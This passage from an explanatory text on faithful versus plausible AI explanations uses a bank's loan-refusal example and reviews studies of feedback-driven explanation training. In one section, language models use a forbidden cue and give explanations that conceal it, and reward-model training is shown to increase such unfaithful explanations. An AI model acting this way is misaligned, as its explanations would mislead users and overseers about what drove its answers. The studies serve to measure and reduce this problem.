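An objection in a conversation affects only the rest of that conversation, but a bank can also use feedback to train the model. It can train the model to produce explanations that loan officers rate more highly, or use their corrections to teach it which features to use. Training changes the model's weights, so earlier fidelity scores no longer apply and the bank has to test the explanations against the new model.

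In the first bank's additive model, the weights are 0.40 for postcode and 0.15 for income, and the loan officer wants an explanation with these numbers swapped. Training might swap the weights themselves, which would make her version faithful. It might instead change only the explanation, and her version would then be as unfaithful as before.

The officer would see the same explanation in both cases and be equally pleased with it. To tell the cases apart, the bank can run the new model on pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. If one extra unit of postcode risk still adds 0.40 to the refusal score, only the explanation has changed, whereas an increase of 0.15 would show that the way the model makes decisions has changed too.

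### Rewarding explanations that read well

Developers rarely have enough human ratings to score every response a language model produces in training, so they often use a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a response. The reward model receives the prompt and the response but no information about how the language model reached its answer.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested in *Truthful or Fabricated?* whether such training encourages explanations that hide what influenced the answer. They put a useful cue in the prompt and told the language model not to use it. Using the cue makes the model more likely to give the answer that the reward model scores highly, but mentioning the cue would reveal that the model broke the instruction. The model may therefore earn the most reward by using the cue without mentioning it.

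They built two settings:

- In Math Book, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra question. The prompt includes a "math book" of three problems with solutions to two of them, one of which is the question itself. The model must not use the solutions.
- In BiasQA, the model chooses a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence about someone with a particular job, such as a toolmaker. It must not rely on stereotypes about who does that job.

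A preliminary check on 200 maths problems confirmed the incentive to hide use of the solutions. Correct responses that admitted using the solutions got lower rewards than those that didn't, but only when the prompt forbade using them.

To measure how much the language model relied on each cue, Ferreira and colleagues ran it again with the cue replaced. They swapped the solution for one to an unrelated problem, or the job for a neutral word such as "person". A larger language model judged whether each explanation acknowledged the cue. If replacing a cue changes the answers but the explanations rarely mention it, the explanations are leaving out something that influenced the answers.

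In the first experiment, a reward model with 27 billion parameters picked the best of 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights were not changed. In the table, the "cued answer" is the correct one in Math Book and the stereotypical pronoun in BiasQA.

| | Math Book, one response | Math Book, best of 16 | BiasQA, one response | BiasQA, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cued answer, with the cue | 75.2% | 93.6% | 56.7% | 72.4% |
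| Cued answer, without the cue | 56.4% | 78.6% | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 18.8 | 15.0 | 7.6 | 20.9 |
| Explanations acknowledging the cue | 2.7% | 1.7% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The Math Book results show that the model relied heavily on the solutions and almost never acknowledged them, both before and after selection. Ferreira and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose to 93.6% while acknowledgment fell to 1.7%, but these changes are weaker evidence than they seem. Accuracy rose even more without the solution, so the reward model was partly just selecting better answers, and the cue's contribution shrank. The fall in acknowledgment was within the variation between repeated runs.

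The BiasQA results are stronger. Selection barely changed the share of stereotypical answers when the job was missing but raised it by almost 16 percentage points when the job was present. Acknowledgment rose by only 7 percentage points. The acknowledgment figure is less certain because the model that judged acknowledgment agreed with the researchers' labels in only 79% of BiasQA cases, compared with 95% in Math Book.

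Ferreira and colleagues then changed the language model's weights. For each training question, the model wrote ten responses, and a reward model identified the best and the worst. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation made the model more likely to produce responses like the best one and less likely to produce responses like the worst.

The test was repeated on the trained models. A response counted as unfaithful if the model gave the cued answer without acknowledging the cue and did not give that answer when the cue was missing. Training with the 27-billion-parameter reward model increased the share of unfaithful responses from 24.8% to 27.2% in Math Book and from 13.7% to 20.8% in BiasQA. Training with an 8-billion-parameter reward model made little difference in either setting.

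These figures come from the model's single most likely response. When the researchers used the majority answer from 16 responses instead, the unfaithful share in Math Book rose from 27.2% to about 34% with both reward models. In BiasQA, it rose from 14.1% to 25.0% with the larger reward model but fell to 9.8% with the smaller one. Preference optimisation can thus make explanations less faithful, but whether and how much it does depends on the reward model.

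No people rated the responses in these experiments, but a loan officer rating a chatbot's explanations would have the same problem as the reward model, since she would also see only the text.

### Telling the reward model about the cue

Ferreira and colleagues propose giving the reward model the result of the test. Before the reward model scores a response, their software checks what the language model answers without the cue. If the answer is different, the software adds a sentence to the response saying that the language model used the cue. The reward model can then penalise responses that broke the instruction, even if their explanations don't disclose this.

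One version adds the admission whenever the two answers differ. The other adds it only if the model gave the cued answer with the cue and a different one without it. The second requires the developer to know which answer the cue favours, but it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a model chooses the stereotypical pronoun 60% of the time regardless of the job. Two independent runs would differ 48% of the time by chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so the first version would wrongly add an admission to 48% of responses. The second would wrongly add one to 24%.

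When the 27-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 16 responses, the second version removed 41% of the cue's effect in Math Book and 71% in BiasQA, compared with 9% and 32% for the first version. Adding the admission to every response had little effect, so the improvement came from knowing which responses had relied on the cue.

The next table shows the share of unfaithful responses after preference optimisation, again based on the most likely response.

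| Setting and size of reward model | Before training | No admissions | Admission if answers differ | Admission only for cued answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book, 8 billion | 24.8% | 25.7% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| Math Book, 27 billion | 24.8% | 27.2% | 28.3% | 23.6% |
| BiasQA, 8 billion | 13.7% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| BiasQA, 27 billion | 13.7% | 20.8% | 10.7% | 12.3% |

The remedy helped much more in BiasQA than in Math Book. In Math Book, the majority answers were still unfaithful more often than before training, about 32% of the time even with the more selective version.

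The remedy also did little to make explanations acknowledge the cue more often. With the best of 16 responses, acknowledgment in Math Book rose only from 1.7% to 1.8% under the more selective version, and in BiasQA it fell slightly. The improvement came mainly from favouring responses that did not depend on the cue. That is the right result if the bank has forbidden the chatbot to use postcodes, but it is less useful if the bank allows the chatbot to use a feature and wants its explanations to mention it.

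Developers also have to know which influence to look for and how to remove it completely. A bank could replace the postcode with a neutral one, but the application might still name the applicant's local branch or her children's school. The recommendation might then stay the same even though her address had determined it.

### Rewarding measured faithfulness

Training can instead reward an explanation for mentioning an influence. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted something into a question, checked whether it changed the model's answer, and gave the model's explanation a reward of 1 in two cases:

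- The insertion changed the answer, and the explanation mentions it.
- The insertion did not change the answer, and the explanation does not mention it.

Any other explanation earned 0. The insertions were either single words, such as "secretly", or statements of someone's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". For each question, the model wrote 16 explanations of an answer it had already given. Training made explanations with above-average rewards more likely.

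Copying the whole input gives a model no advantage under this reward, unlike in the inserted-word test. Cheah and colleagues balanced the questions so that the insertion changed the answer in half of them. A model that always mentioned the insertion in its explanations would therefore be rewarded only half the time, as would one that never mentioned it.

Their fidelity score, Phi-CCT, is the correlation between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose the insertion changes the answer to 50 of 100 questions. If the model mentions the insertion in 40 of those 50 and in 10 of the other 50, the score is 0.6. If the model always or never mentions it, the score counts as 0.

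Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, both with 8 billion parameters, on questions about whether one sentence implies another and about social situations. They then tested the models on new questions of the same types and on two unfamiliar tasks.

| Model and insertion | Familiar tasks, before | Familiar tasks, after | Unfamiliar tasks, before | Unfamiliar tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
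| Llama, words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

Scores rose in all four rows of the table on familiar tasks, but only Qwen's explanations of the influence of opinions did as well on unfamiliar ones. Cheah and colleagues describe generalisation to new tasks as consistent, but the other three rows do not support this. Training on one type of insertion had little effect on scores for the other. The clearest gain across types on familiar tasks was Llama's, from 0.05 to 0.18, but the paper's text and table disagree about which training produced it.

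The reward also depends on how the software detects a mention. In one example, adding "smilingly" to a statement about a fashion model changed Qwen's answer. Its original explanation discussed "the idea of smiling", but the software didn't count this as a mention. After training on opinions, its explanation contained the exact word "smilingly" and received the reward. In another example, inserting "tutorially" changed Llama's answer. The trained model's explanation also received a reward, although it repeated the word in passing and gave a different reason for the answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from repeating inserted words rather than explaining their effect. Cheah and colleagues found no overall increase in copying from the question, but a single repeated word would hardly affect that measure.

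In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became much better at this, but their explanations still did not mention the insertions. A bank cannot assume that its chatbot will mention an influence in an explanation just because it can identify that influence when asked.

Training on explanations can also change a model's answers, because the same weights produce both. Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions changed the answers before training began, and did not update these results as the weights changed. Suppose the word "small" in "a small flat" originally made the chatbot advise against a loan, but no longer does after some training. An explanation that blames "small" would still earn a reward, although it is true only of the original model.

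The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the final scores used the new models' answers or the original ones. If the scores used the original answers, they don't measure faithfulness to the new models. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how far the answers had drifted or whether the models still performed well, and they recommend repeating the test throughout training.

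Their trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they did not mention an insertion. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention something irrelevant, but they can also be less complete. The study did not measure plausibility, so it does not show whether people would like the new explanations. Neither this study nor the one by Ferreira and colleagues, who also tested a model with 3 billion parameters, shows how these methods would affect the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

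### Marking the evidence a model should use

Users can correct a feature attribution by marking the evidence the model ought to use, such as the part of an image that contains the object. Explanation-guided learning then trains the model to match the marks. In its classic form, training minimises

prediction error + λ × (difference between the explanation and the user's marks)

where a higher λ gives the marks more weight.

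The explanation in this formula is often a gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in each feature. In the bank's additive model, the gradient for postcode is its weight, 0.40. Pushing this gradient to zero removes postcode from the model, so the basis for the model's output changes along with the explanation.

This need not happen in a more complex model. Suppose a model adds 0.40 to the refusal score of anyone whose postcode risk is more than half a unit above average. For an applicant one unit above average, a tiny change in postcode risk does not change the score, so the gradient is zero. The explanation therefore gives postcode no influence, and the training has nothing to correct, even though replacing her postcode with an average one would lower her score by 0.40.

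Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested how often better-looking explanations come with better reasons for a model's predictions. They trained image classifiers to recognise items of clothing pasted onto unrelated photographs. Each image also contained a shortcut to the answer, either a coloured square in the corner, a particular type of background or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the clothing 50%, 80% or 95% of the time, depending on the dataset. In place of a user's marks, they used an automatically generated outline of the clothing.

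Some of the training methods changed the explanations, either by penalising attributions outside the outline or by making the whole attribution resemble the outline. Others used the outline to change the training images. The most successful of these also trained the model on images of the clothing against a plain background.

The researchers scored the trained models in four ways:

- Robustness is accuracy on images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer.
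- Reliance is accuracy on images that contain only the clothing, minus accuracy on images that contain only the shortcut.
- Plausibility is mainly the share of the attribution that falls on the clothing.
- Fidelity compares two deletion tests, one removing the highest-ranked parts of the image first and the other the lowest-ranked. It is high if the prediction changes quickly in the first test and slowly in the second.

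Reliance can show whether a model's reasons have changed. Suppose a classifier is right about 50% of images containing only the clothing and 90% of those containing only the shortcut. Its reliance score is the difference, −40 points. If training changes these figures to 75% and 45%, the score rises to +30, and the model now depends more on the clothing. If both figures stay the same while the attribution moves onto the clothing, only the explanation has changed. Both figures matter because the score can also rise if the model just gets worse at using the shortcut.

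| Measure | Training on the clothing alone | Training on the attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Average gains of up to 4.8 points | Average gains of at most 1.6 points |
| Reliance | Clearest shift towards the clothing | Smaller and less consistent shifts |
| Plausibility | Modest gains | Average gains of up to 14 points |
| Fidelity | Often fell | Rose in some cases |

The methods that most improved the explanations differed from those that most improved the model. Training on the clothing alone worked best when the shortcut was a coloured square or a background that strongly predicted the answer, because isolating the clothing removed the shortcut. It worked less well for tints, which covered the clothing too. A bank would have a similar problem if it removed postcodes from its training data but left in other features that the model could use to infer them.

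A classifier trained with all the methods together, on images whose coloured square matched the clothing 95% of the time, became more robust and relied more on the clothing. Its explanations became more plausible but scored lower on fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanations had shifted towards the clothing more than the model had. The original classifier's explanations could score highly on fidelity because they pointed to the square, which it was using, so high fidelity does not mean that a model relies on the right features.

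Fidelity can also fall when the model improves. On images whose background matched the clothing 95% of the time, training on the clothing alone made the classifier more robust and less reliant on the background. However, fidelity fell for all six explanation methods tested. After a successful correction, a bank should therefore check whether its usual explanation method is still faithful to the model.

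These results come from artificial images and two types of classifier, and shortcuts in real data may be harder to isolate. Dembinsky and colleagues note that training on attributions can be useful when the marks reflect real causes, as in earlier work that derived the marks from the physical stress around cracks in a material. But they show that none of the four scores can replace the others.

For the bank, the key comparison is between the measured effect of postcode and the number in the explanation. Before training, both were 0.40. Training could have the following results:

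| Measured effect after training | Number in the explanation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The reasons changed, and the explanation is faithful about postcode |
| 0.40 | 0 | Only the account changed |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | Both changed, but the explanation changed more |
| 0 | 0.40 | The reasons changed, but the explanation still describes the old model |

The bank would need to measure the effect on varied applications that it did not use in training, because a model may stop using a feature in familiar cases but not in new ones. In some tests, the bank should also change related features together to check whether the model now infers the postcode from other information.

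### Editing the model's rules

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes CoExplain, a system that lets users rewrite a model's explanation and then makes the model follow it. CoExplain shows users a decision tree fitted to imitate a neural network. Users can add, remove or change rules in the tree, and the software builds a new network from the edited tree.

Each rule in the tree becomes a small calculation. If p and q are 1 when two conditions hold and 0 when they don't, the network represents "both hold" as

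max(0, p + q − 1)

This is 1 only if p and q are both 1. When several paths through the tree lead to the same decision, the network adds their results and caps the total at 1. Chen and colleagues describe the conversion as exact, but to make the network trainable, they replace each yes-or-no condition with a smooth function that gives values between 0 and 1. The network and the tree may therefore give different decisions for cases near a threshold.

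The user can then ask the software to improve the rules by training the network on data. It can either adjust only the thresholds, such as changing an age limit from 38 to 40, or reorganise the whole tree. When it reorganises the tree, training minimises

error on the data + λ₁ × (difference from the user's decisions) + λ₂ × (difference from the user's tree)

The user sets λ₁ and λ₂ with sliders, sees the proposed tree beside her own and decides which changes to accept.

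Belief revision theory studies how to incorporate information that conflicts with existing beliefs. It distinguishes revising a description that was wrong all along from updating one because the thing described has changed. The loan officer could intend either when she deletes postcode from the tree, but CoExplain always treats the deletion as an instruction to change the model. A general principle of the theory is to give up as few existing beliefs as possible, and the two λ terms similarly discourage the software from discarding more of the user's rules than the data require.

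Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain with 43 people, who worked on predicting income, house prices and heart disease. Participants first learned a guideline rule for each task. One group could only read an explanation of an existing model, a second could edit rules by hand, and a third could also use the software's improvements. The researchers had deliberately trained the existing model on data that followed a different pattern from the guideline. Participants then predicted the model's decisions in 20 cases per task, first without the explanation and then with it.

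| Average result | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' correct predictions with the explanation: income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| House prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Model's accuracy on data like its original training data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model's accuracy on data that fit the guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |

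Participants who could edit predicted their model's decisions much better than those who could only read. Chen and colleagues call this measure "user-AI faithfulness" and attribute the improvement partly to active learning, since people remember rules better when they write them. But readers had to understand a model that conflicted with what they had just learned, while editors were predicting a model built from rules they had written themselves. One participant remarked, "I know the rule well because I created it." The study therefore shows that editing can make a model more predictable to its user, but it doesn't show that editors would understand an unfamiliar model any better.

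Accuracy on the original type of data fell by 19 points with manual editing and 9 points with CoExplain. Models in the editing groups did better on data that fit the guideline, but the overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant. In an earlier study of 14 people, most preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones. A loan officer with mistaken beliefs could therefore make the model worse even though its explanation remains faithful.

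Editing rules can be faster than correcting individual decisions. CoExplain users spent an average of 3.4 minutes editing, compared with 7.2 minutes for those who edited by hand. Chen and colleagues estimated that someone would need to label 148 heart disease cases, taking about 16 minutes, to bring a model equally close to the guideline.

The software's improvements can also reverse what the user intended. Users can lock a threshold, but when the software reorganises a tree, it only penalises changes to protected rules and can still make them. If the officer deletes postcode, the software may propose putting it back because postcode improves accuracy. She could reject the change, but participants accepted about 90% of the software's edits. One participant gave up on including a house's age after the software repeatedly removed it.

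On a separate measure, which is closer to a fidelity score, the trees agreed with their networks in about 97% of cases on average. At that rate, the tree's decision would differ from the network's for about 30 of every 1,000 applicants, so the bank would have to check each case before sending an explanation based on the tree.

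## Measuring the trade-off over repeated rounds

To find out how much adapting to feedback reduces faithfulness, a developer has to score the same explanations for both faithfulness and plausibility. Several studies have done this, but most score each explanation only once, and their conclusions differ.

### Studies that score both properties once

Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, compared six feature-attribution methods on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognising what a user is asking for, and labelling the topic of newsgroup messages. They explained the predictions of two language classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, and used three fidelity tests, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency. To measure plausibility, they compared each method's ranking of the words with GPT-4's ranking. GPT-4 saw the text and the predicted label but not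 the classifier. Its rankings correlated with one human researcher's at 0.71 to 0.86.

The methods with the highest fidelity also agreed well with GPT-4 on which words were most important. On the topic task with BERT, comprehensiveness, a measure of fidelity, was 0.89 for Shapley values and 0.69 for LIME, but at most 0.44 for the four methods based on attention or gradients. On the other two tasks, Shapley values and LIME shared more than 60% of their top four words with GPT-4. Lu and Ma conclude that developers could optimise both properties together.

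However, the evidence for plausibility is weak because the texts in those two tasks averaged only seven to nine words. Four words picked at random from a seven-word sentence would include, on average, 57% of GPT-4's top four. The methods' rankings of all the words in a sentence correlated only weakly with GPT-4's.

GPT-4's own ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.58 on the topic task, higher than that of any attention or gradient method, although GPT-4 had no information about the classifier's computation. This suggests that the classifier mostly relied on words a person would also pick. A ranking made without information about the computation would probably do much worse on a model that relied on something unexpected, such as a postcode.

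The models' general ability may explain much of the link that Yeo and colleagues found between plausibility and Causal Faithfulness. Across their six models, each tested on 100 questions per task, Causal Faithfulness correlates with accuracy at 0.98 on the sentence-inference task and 0.85 on the common-sense task. With six models, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

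Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, scored six language models on questions about pain management and medical research.

| Model | Pain: plausibility | Pain: faithfulness | Research: plausibility | Research: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Meditron | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| MMed-Llama 3 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
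| Gemma | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

The correlation between plausibility and faithfulness was 0.37 for the pain questions and 0.79 for the research questions. Gemma had the highest plausibility score on both sets, but its faithfulness was 0.23 on one and 0.65 on the other, so a plausibility score is weak evidence of faithfulness even for a single model.

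Both scores have flaws. Half of the plausibility score is consistency, which was at least 0.96 for every model, so a model that kept repeating the same wrong explanation would still score almost 0.5. Part of the faithfulness score depends on how the model responds when its explanation is contradicted, as in FaithLM, so models that accept almost any claim also score higher.

Newer results are mixed too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares three kinds of highlighted text. Highlights showing how passages interact did best on most measures, but they traded off comprehensiveness against agreement with human annotators. *CAuSE* (2025), which explains classifiers that combine images and text, reports that an alternative explainer wrote explanations closer to human ones but matched the classifier's predictions less well.

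In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), by contrast, training that made explanations more consistent with answers barely changed their plausibility. On a sample of 80 explanations, three annotators gave an average rating of 2.92 out of 3 before training, which left almost no room for improvement, and 2.88 after it.

### What a correlation leaves open

A correlation across models or methods does not show what happens when feedback changes one explanation. Suppose a weak model's explanations score 0.4 on both fidelity and plausibility, and a strong model's score 0.8 on both, so the two measures correlate perfectly. If adapting each model's explanations to a user adds 0.1 to plausibility and takes 0.1 from fidelity, the weak model's explanations score 0.3 on fidelity and 0.5 on plausibility, and the strong model's score 0.7 and 0.9. The correlation is still perfect, although adaptation made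 both models' explanations less faithful.

These studies also score plausibility against a reference or a general rater, not against the beliefs of the user to whom the software adapts.

### The Pareto frontier

If a Pareto filter like AlignXAI's compared explanations only on fidelity and plausibility, the explanations it kept would form the Pareto frontier. The table shows invented scores for five explanations of the first bank's refusal.

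| Explanation | Fidelity | Plausibility | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Postcode first, figures only | 0.95 | 0.30 | Yes |
| B. Postcode first, with a sentence about local default rates | 0.90 | 0.60 | Yes |
| C. Postcode and income as equal reasons | 0.60 | 0.70 | Yes |
| D. Postcode first, in a table of 40 features | 0.85 | 0.20 | No |
| E. Income only | 0.35 | 0.90 | Yes |

Replacing D with B improves both scores, so that change involves no trade-off. Moving from A to B raises plausibility by 0.30 and lowers fidelity by 0.05, which many banks would accept. Moving from B to C raises plausibility by only 0.10 and lowers fidelity by 0.30. The exchange rate, or the fidelity lost per unit of plausibility gained, is 0.17 from A to B and 3 from B to C.

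A single weighted score hides these rates. With equal weights, A and E both score 0.625, although the officer would doubt A's largely accurate explanation and believe E's largely inaccurate one. C never scores highest, whatever the weights. It beats B only if plausibility gets more than 75% of the weight, and E beats both at those weights.

Shailya and colleagues combine their two scores into a harmonic mean, which penalises imbalance:

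combined score = 2 × plausibility × faithfulness ÷ (plausibility + faithfulness)

This formula treats the two properties as interchangeable. It gives 0.46 to A and 0.50 to E, so the explanation that leaves out the postcode ranks higher. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) plots a frontier for a different pair of properties and lets the decision-maker choose a point on it.

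Explanations often start below the frontier. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) reports that methods such as LIME do not reliably produce optimal explanations when developers want to balance faithfulness against properties such as robustness. If the same is true of plausibility, early feedback could improve both faithfulness and plausibility, as replacing D with B does, and the trade-off would begin only when the explanation reached the frontier. Researchers who stopped after one round might then wrongly conclude that adapting to feedback does not reduce faithfulness.

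### Published studies with several rounds

A brief search of preprints found no study that tracked how faithful explanations stayed to an unchanged model over several rounds of human feedback, though one may exist. The closest was *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), which kept the model fixed and asked people to rate the model's explanations in each round, but did not measure fidelity.

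In their third experiment, 94 students completed three rounds of 15 textbook excerpts. A simple classifier labelled each excerpt as history or computer science and listed the five words that had contributed most to the label. One group reviewed the output without expecting the system to change. Another corrected the labels and rated the words, and a third also chose better words. Although the system never changed, the researchers told the last two groups that it would learn from their feedback and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds for a supposed update.

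Participants nevertheless rated the words as significantly more relevant in the third round than in the first, with no significant difference between the groups. They also believed that the classifier had become more accurate, although it was right 80% of the time in every round. The order of the excerpts cannot explain this, because the researchers varied it.

Perceived accuracy also rose in an earlier version of the experiment with 144 online workers, but relevance ratings did not differ significantly between any two rounds. In a face-detection task with 107 people, perceived accuracy fell, even though actual accuracy again stayed at 80%. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people came to accept the text classifier's reasoning as they spent time with it, whereas mistakes about faces were obvious and memorable. Ratings can drift in either direction when nothing has changed, so a rise over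 several rounds is not enough to show that adaptation has worked.

Other studies with repeated feedback leave the same gap. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) showed people sessions of five feedback rounds, but the model was learning throughout, so a change in the explanation could reflect a change in the model. In *Improved Explanatory Efficacy on Human Affect and Workload through Interactive Process* (2019), participants reported their effort, frustration and mood after each iteration. Those who could give feedback were more satisfied and felt they understood the system better, but these reports don't measure how faithful the explanations were to the model.

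### An experiment that would measure it

A bank could run the missing experiment with its own loan officers:

1. Freeze the model and give each officer one refused application, which stays the same in every round.
2. Before showing any explanation, ask her how she thinks the model weighs each feature and, separately, how she thinks it should.
3. Show the explanation, record her rating and her feedback, and let the software adapt the explanation. Repeat this for five rounds.
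4. Save every version and score it on at least two fidelity tests, one of which the software never uses.
5. Give each version to new readers and ask them to predict the model's decisions on altered applications.

The application has to stay the same in every round because an officer may find one refusal easier to accept than another. Every officer also has to remain in the results for all five rounds. If officers dropped out after accepting an explanation, the later averages would cover only those who were hardest to please. To avoid this, the bank can carry the accepted version's scores forward into the remaining rounds.

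The software may use one fidelity test to reject poor candidates, but it is then selecting explanations for their scores on that test. Shanklin and colleagues showed that different tests can rank the same explanations differently, so a version can pass one test while getting worse on another. A test not used in the adaptation can reveal this, especially if it perturbs the application differently.

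The bank also needs comparison groups. In one, the software receives random feedback in the same form and amount as real feedback. In another, it ignores the officers' feedback and generates a new explanation from the model in each round. The bank should assign officers to groups at random and tell them afterwards what the software did.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives a reason to include a group that sees random explanations. It reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Highlighting words with LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points over showing the AI's prediction alone, but highlighting words at random raised it by 7. Without the random group, researchers could have attributed all 10 points to which words LIME highlighted.

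### Testing whether readers can predict the model

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a prediction test with two phases. The predictor first sees the original input, the model's answer and an altered input, and guesses the model's answer to the altered input. The predictor then guesses again with the explanation. If accuracy rises from 60% without the explanation to 72% with it, the gain is 12 percentage points, which is a 30% reduction in errors (12 ÷ 40).

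The guess without an explanation is essential because people already have expectations. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) addresses people's tendency to project their beliefs onto an AI. Guo and colleagues recommend a pilot without explanations to see how much predictions could improve. If officers already predict 95% of decisions correctly, the experiment can hardly detect a benefit.

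The test should also separate understanding from copying. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants saw explanations during practice but not during the test. They took a test example after every two practice examples, because people in an earlier study had struggled to remember what they had learned. During practice, they also tried to change the model's prediction by editing a text. Officers could try this with an application, which would show whether they could give a refused applicant useful advice.

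Language models are a cheaper source of predictions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, self-explanations improved their predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and removed 11% to 36.5% of the errors. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanation if they can work out the answer from the input.

The choice of predictor can reverse the result. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain their behaviour and gave the explanations to five predictors, all language models, of varying ability. The explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A bank that wants to know what loan officers learn from its explanations should therefore use loan officers as the predictors.

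### An invented example with five rounds

Suppose the bank assigns 100 officers to each of three groups: real feedback, random feedback and regeneration without feedback. All the figures that follow are invented. Officers rate plausibility from 1 to 7, and both fidelity tests run from 0 to 1. The software discards any version that scores below 0.90 on its own fidelity test. With real feedback, the averages are:

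| Round | Plausibility rating | Fidelity, software's test | Fidelity, held-out test | New readers' correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.0 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 70% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 69% |
| 2 | 5.1 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 66% |
| 3 | 5.5 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 62% |
| 4 | 5.8 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 59% |
| 5 | 6.0 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 57% |

As the explanations adapt, ratings rise by two points, while fidelity falls by only 0.02 on the software's own test but by 0.32 on the held-out test. The trade-off also worsens, from a loss of 0.10 in held-out fidelity per rating point in the first round to 0.20 in each of the last three, so the bank might decide to stop early.

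New readers who see no explanation predict 58% of the model's decisions correctly. The original explanation raises this to 70%, but readers who see the fifth version do no better than those who see none. If accuracy had stayed at 70% with the fifth version, the held-out test might have been detecting differences that do not matter to readers, or the altered applications might have been too easy.

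The other groups change how much of this the bank can attribute to the officers' feedback.

| Group | Change in rating by round 5 | Change in held-out fidelity | Change in correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real feedback | +2.0 | −0.32 | −13 points |
| Random feedback | +0.7 | −0.12 | −5 points |
| Regeneration without feedback | +0.8 | −0.01 | 0 |

Ratings rise by 0.8 even when the software ignores the officers' feedback, perhaps because they get used to the explanations. Real feedback therefore accounts for only 1.2 points of the two-point rise. It also accounts for 0.31 of the loss in fidelity, an average loss of 0.26 per rating point gained, compared with 0.16 before the correction.

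Random feedback lowers fidelity by 0.12 and raises ratings no more than regeneration does. So more than a third of the total loss comes from repeated editing in any direction, and the bank could avoid that part by regenerating the explanation from the model in each round. The remaining 0.20 depends on what the officers asked for. If random feedback had also raised ratings by two points, the bank would have had to conclude that officers liked seeing the explanation change, regardless of what it said.

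The beliefs recorded at the start show who causes the loss. Suppose 75 of the 100 officers who gave real feedback had beliefs further from the model than the first explanation was, and the other 25 had beliefs closer to the model.

| Officers' beliefs at the start | Officers | Change in rating | Held-out fidelity at the start | Held-out fidelity after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further from the model than the explanation | 75 | +2.2 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
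| Closer to the model than the explanation | 25 | +1.4 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The average fall of 0.32 combines a large loss for most officers with a small gain for the rest. Ratings rise in both groups, so the bank could not use them to decide which officers' corrections to accept. It could instead run a fidelity test on each correction, provided this was not the held-out test.
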